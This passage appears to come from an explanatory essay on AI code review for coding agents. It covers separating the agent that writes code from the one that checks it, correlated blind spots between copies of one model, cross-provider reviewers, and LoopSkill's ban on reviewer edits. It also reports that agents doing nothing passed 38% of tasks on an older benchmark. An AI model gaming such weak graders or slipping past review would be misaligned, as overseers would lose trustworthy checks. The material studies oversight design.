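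Programmers call the same principle the separation of maker and checker. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) examined 50 published procedures for running coding agents without step-by-step supervision. Half relied mainly on a fixed check such as a test, and 22% mainly on a model's judgment. Macedo argues that when a model has to judge the work, it should be a different model from the one that did it.

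### Where the analogy fails

An auditor is trained differently from the bookkeeper and can lose a license. Two copies of one model have the same training, so they can overlook the same bug without conspiring, and neither has a career at risk. Paina and colleagues found signs of this similarity when they ran GPT-5.6 Luna several times. Within a given type of bug, the runs typically overlapped about six times as much with one another as with the maintainers' fixes.

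A second copy can still be useful if it starts from a different position. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) describes Kleene, an AI reviewer at the company GA technologies. Developers run it on their own machines before colleagues see the change, and its reviewers start without the coding agent's conversation. They keep an issue only if it could cause a fault or future trouble, affects others who write similar code, and is supported by reasons that would persuade the developer.

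Copies can also work from different information. In the writing system that *Artificial Organisations* describes, one checker can read the sources behind a draft, but the critic can't. This separation can be stricter than in an accounting firm, where a person might read a file against the rules, because a program can't read a file it has no access to. All the roles used models from the Claude 4.5 family, and the checker with the sources still classified 52% of the drafts it reviewed as fabricated. The study didn't test whether a checker from another family would have caught more.

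Pogorelec reports that GitHub compared reviews by one model with reviews by two. On a benchmark of 219 proposed changes, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of critical bugs at a budget of $3 per review. The best single-model arrangement caught 61.3%.

Choosing a reviewer from another company doesn't guarantee that a proper review takes place. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system in which such a reviewer gives advice but may not change the code. The system has to show that the reviewer received all the material and returned a usable answer. Tests with deliberately introduced faults, along with live use, revealed three ways the system could wrongly record a review as successful.

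### Two designs that restrict repairs

LoopSkill, the control system whose reviewer may judge a patch but not repair it, separates the two roles most strictly. A separate component, which can't write code or judge its quality, moves the work forward only if the patch, its author's report and the review all refer to the same version. If `sum_to` changes after the reviewer approves it, the new version needs another review.

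These precautions reduced the number of tasks solved in the time allowed. *LoopSkill* reports a test on real software problems in which each system had 30 minutes per task. An ordinary coding agent solved 14 of 20. A simpler arrangement, with one agent writing and another reviewing, solved 11 of 19, and LoopSkill solved 7 of 19. It didn't formally complete any of the 19, including the seven for which it had a correct patch.

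The result is weak evidence about the effect of the ban on edits alone, because LoopSkill also added many other checks and messages, which all took time. The researchers had planned a larger study but cut it short after seeing early results, and they describe the comparison as exploratory. With so few tasks, the gap between LoopSkill and the simpler arrangement could also be due to chance. Still, a team that wants strict separation should expect the work to take longer, and a longer time limit might have narrowed the gap.

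*Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) presents a method for building tests of how well agents handle business software, and the method restricts where a repair goes. Each test has four parts: an instruction, a starting state, a correct solution and a program that grades the result. If people write these separately, the parts can imply different requirements for the task, so Anchor generates all four from one formal specification.

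A language model then reads the four parts and the specification and flags any disagreement. The fix is to correct the specification, or the code that translates it, and regenerate the parts.

Suppose the specification for `sum_to` leaves out n by mistake, and a critic notices that the instruction sounds wrong. If the critic could edit only the instruction, the wording would improve, but the grading program would still reject a correct function. Correcting the specification changes both the instruction and the grading program. This method can't catch a mistake in the specification that nobody notices, because all four parts would contain the same mistake and so match one another.

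Rana and Ivanov also use checks that don't depend on a model's opinion. An agent that did nothing scored zero on all 300 tasks, and replaying the correct solution earned full marks on all of them. They cite an older benchmark on which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks.

### The argument from speed

This separation takes up reviewers' time, which is already scarce. In the LeadDev survey, 45% of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 38% said reviews had slowed since they adopted AI, compared with 25% who said reviews had sped up.

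*Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites data from Faros AI on 22,000 developers. As teams came to use AI heavily, median review duration rose 441.5%, and pull requests merged without review rose 31.3%. Osmani notes that Faros sells to this market. The figures also don't prove that AI caused the changes.

An AI critic that writes the fix for a small bug can save reviewers time. For example, someone who knows what a function called `sum_to` is meant to do can check a change from `n` to `n + 1` in seconds. Without that quick check, the code may get no human review at all. If a team already merges some pull requests unread, having a critic repair them and a second model check the repairs could make them safer, though not as safe as a careful human review would.

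Other fixes take longer to check, because revisers sometimes turn a one-line repair into sixty lines. Some reports also take a long time to confirm, even when the fix is small. Pogorelec describes a study by the security company Forescout in which automated analysis of networking software took about 10 hours and found 312 possible vulnerabilities. Researchers spent about 80 more hours testing and reviewing them, or about 15 minutes each, and confirmed 99. Security flaws are probably harder to confirm than most bugs, but if a critic had patched all 312 immediately, about two thirds of the patches would have been for vulnerabilities that the researchers did not confirm.

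One compromise is to review riskier changes more closely. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that most low-risk changes at the company ship without human review. The company tracks the defects each engineer introduces, and engineers who ship risky changes without asking for a review lose this freedom until their record improves. Gill would send changes to payments, permissions or databases to an engineer who owns that part of the code.

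Someone still has to recognize which changes are risky, and 68% of the survey's respondents said reviewers don't consistently know. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) introduced a setting that lets Copilot pick the Lite, Balanced or Max tier for each pull request. If Copilot misjudges the risk, a dangerous change could get only a quick review. The size of a change is a poor guide to its risk, because the same small edit to `sum_to` might affect a classroom exercise or every invoice a company sends. Copilot can now search related public repositories for code that depends on a change, which would help it tell these cases apart if the invoicing code were public.
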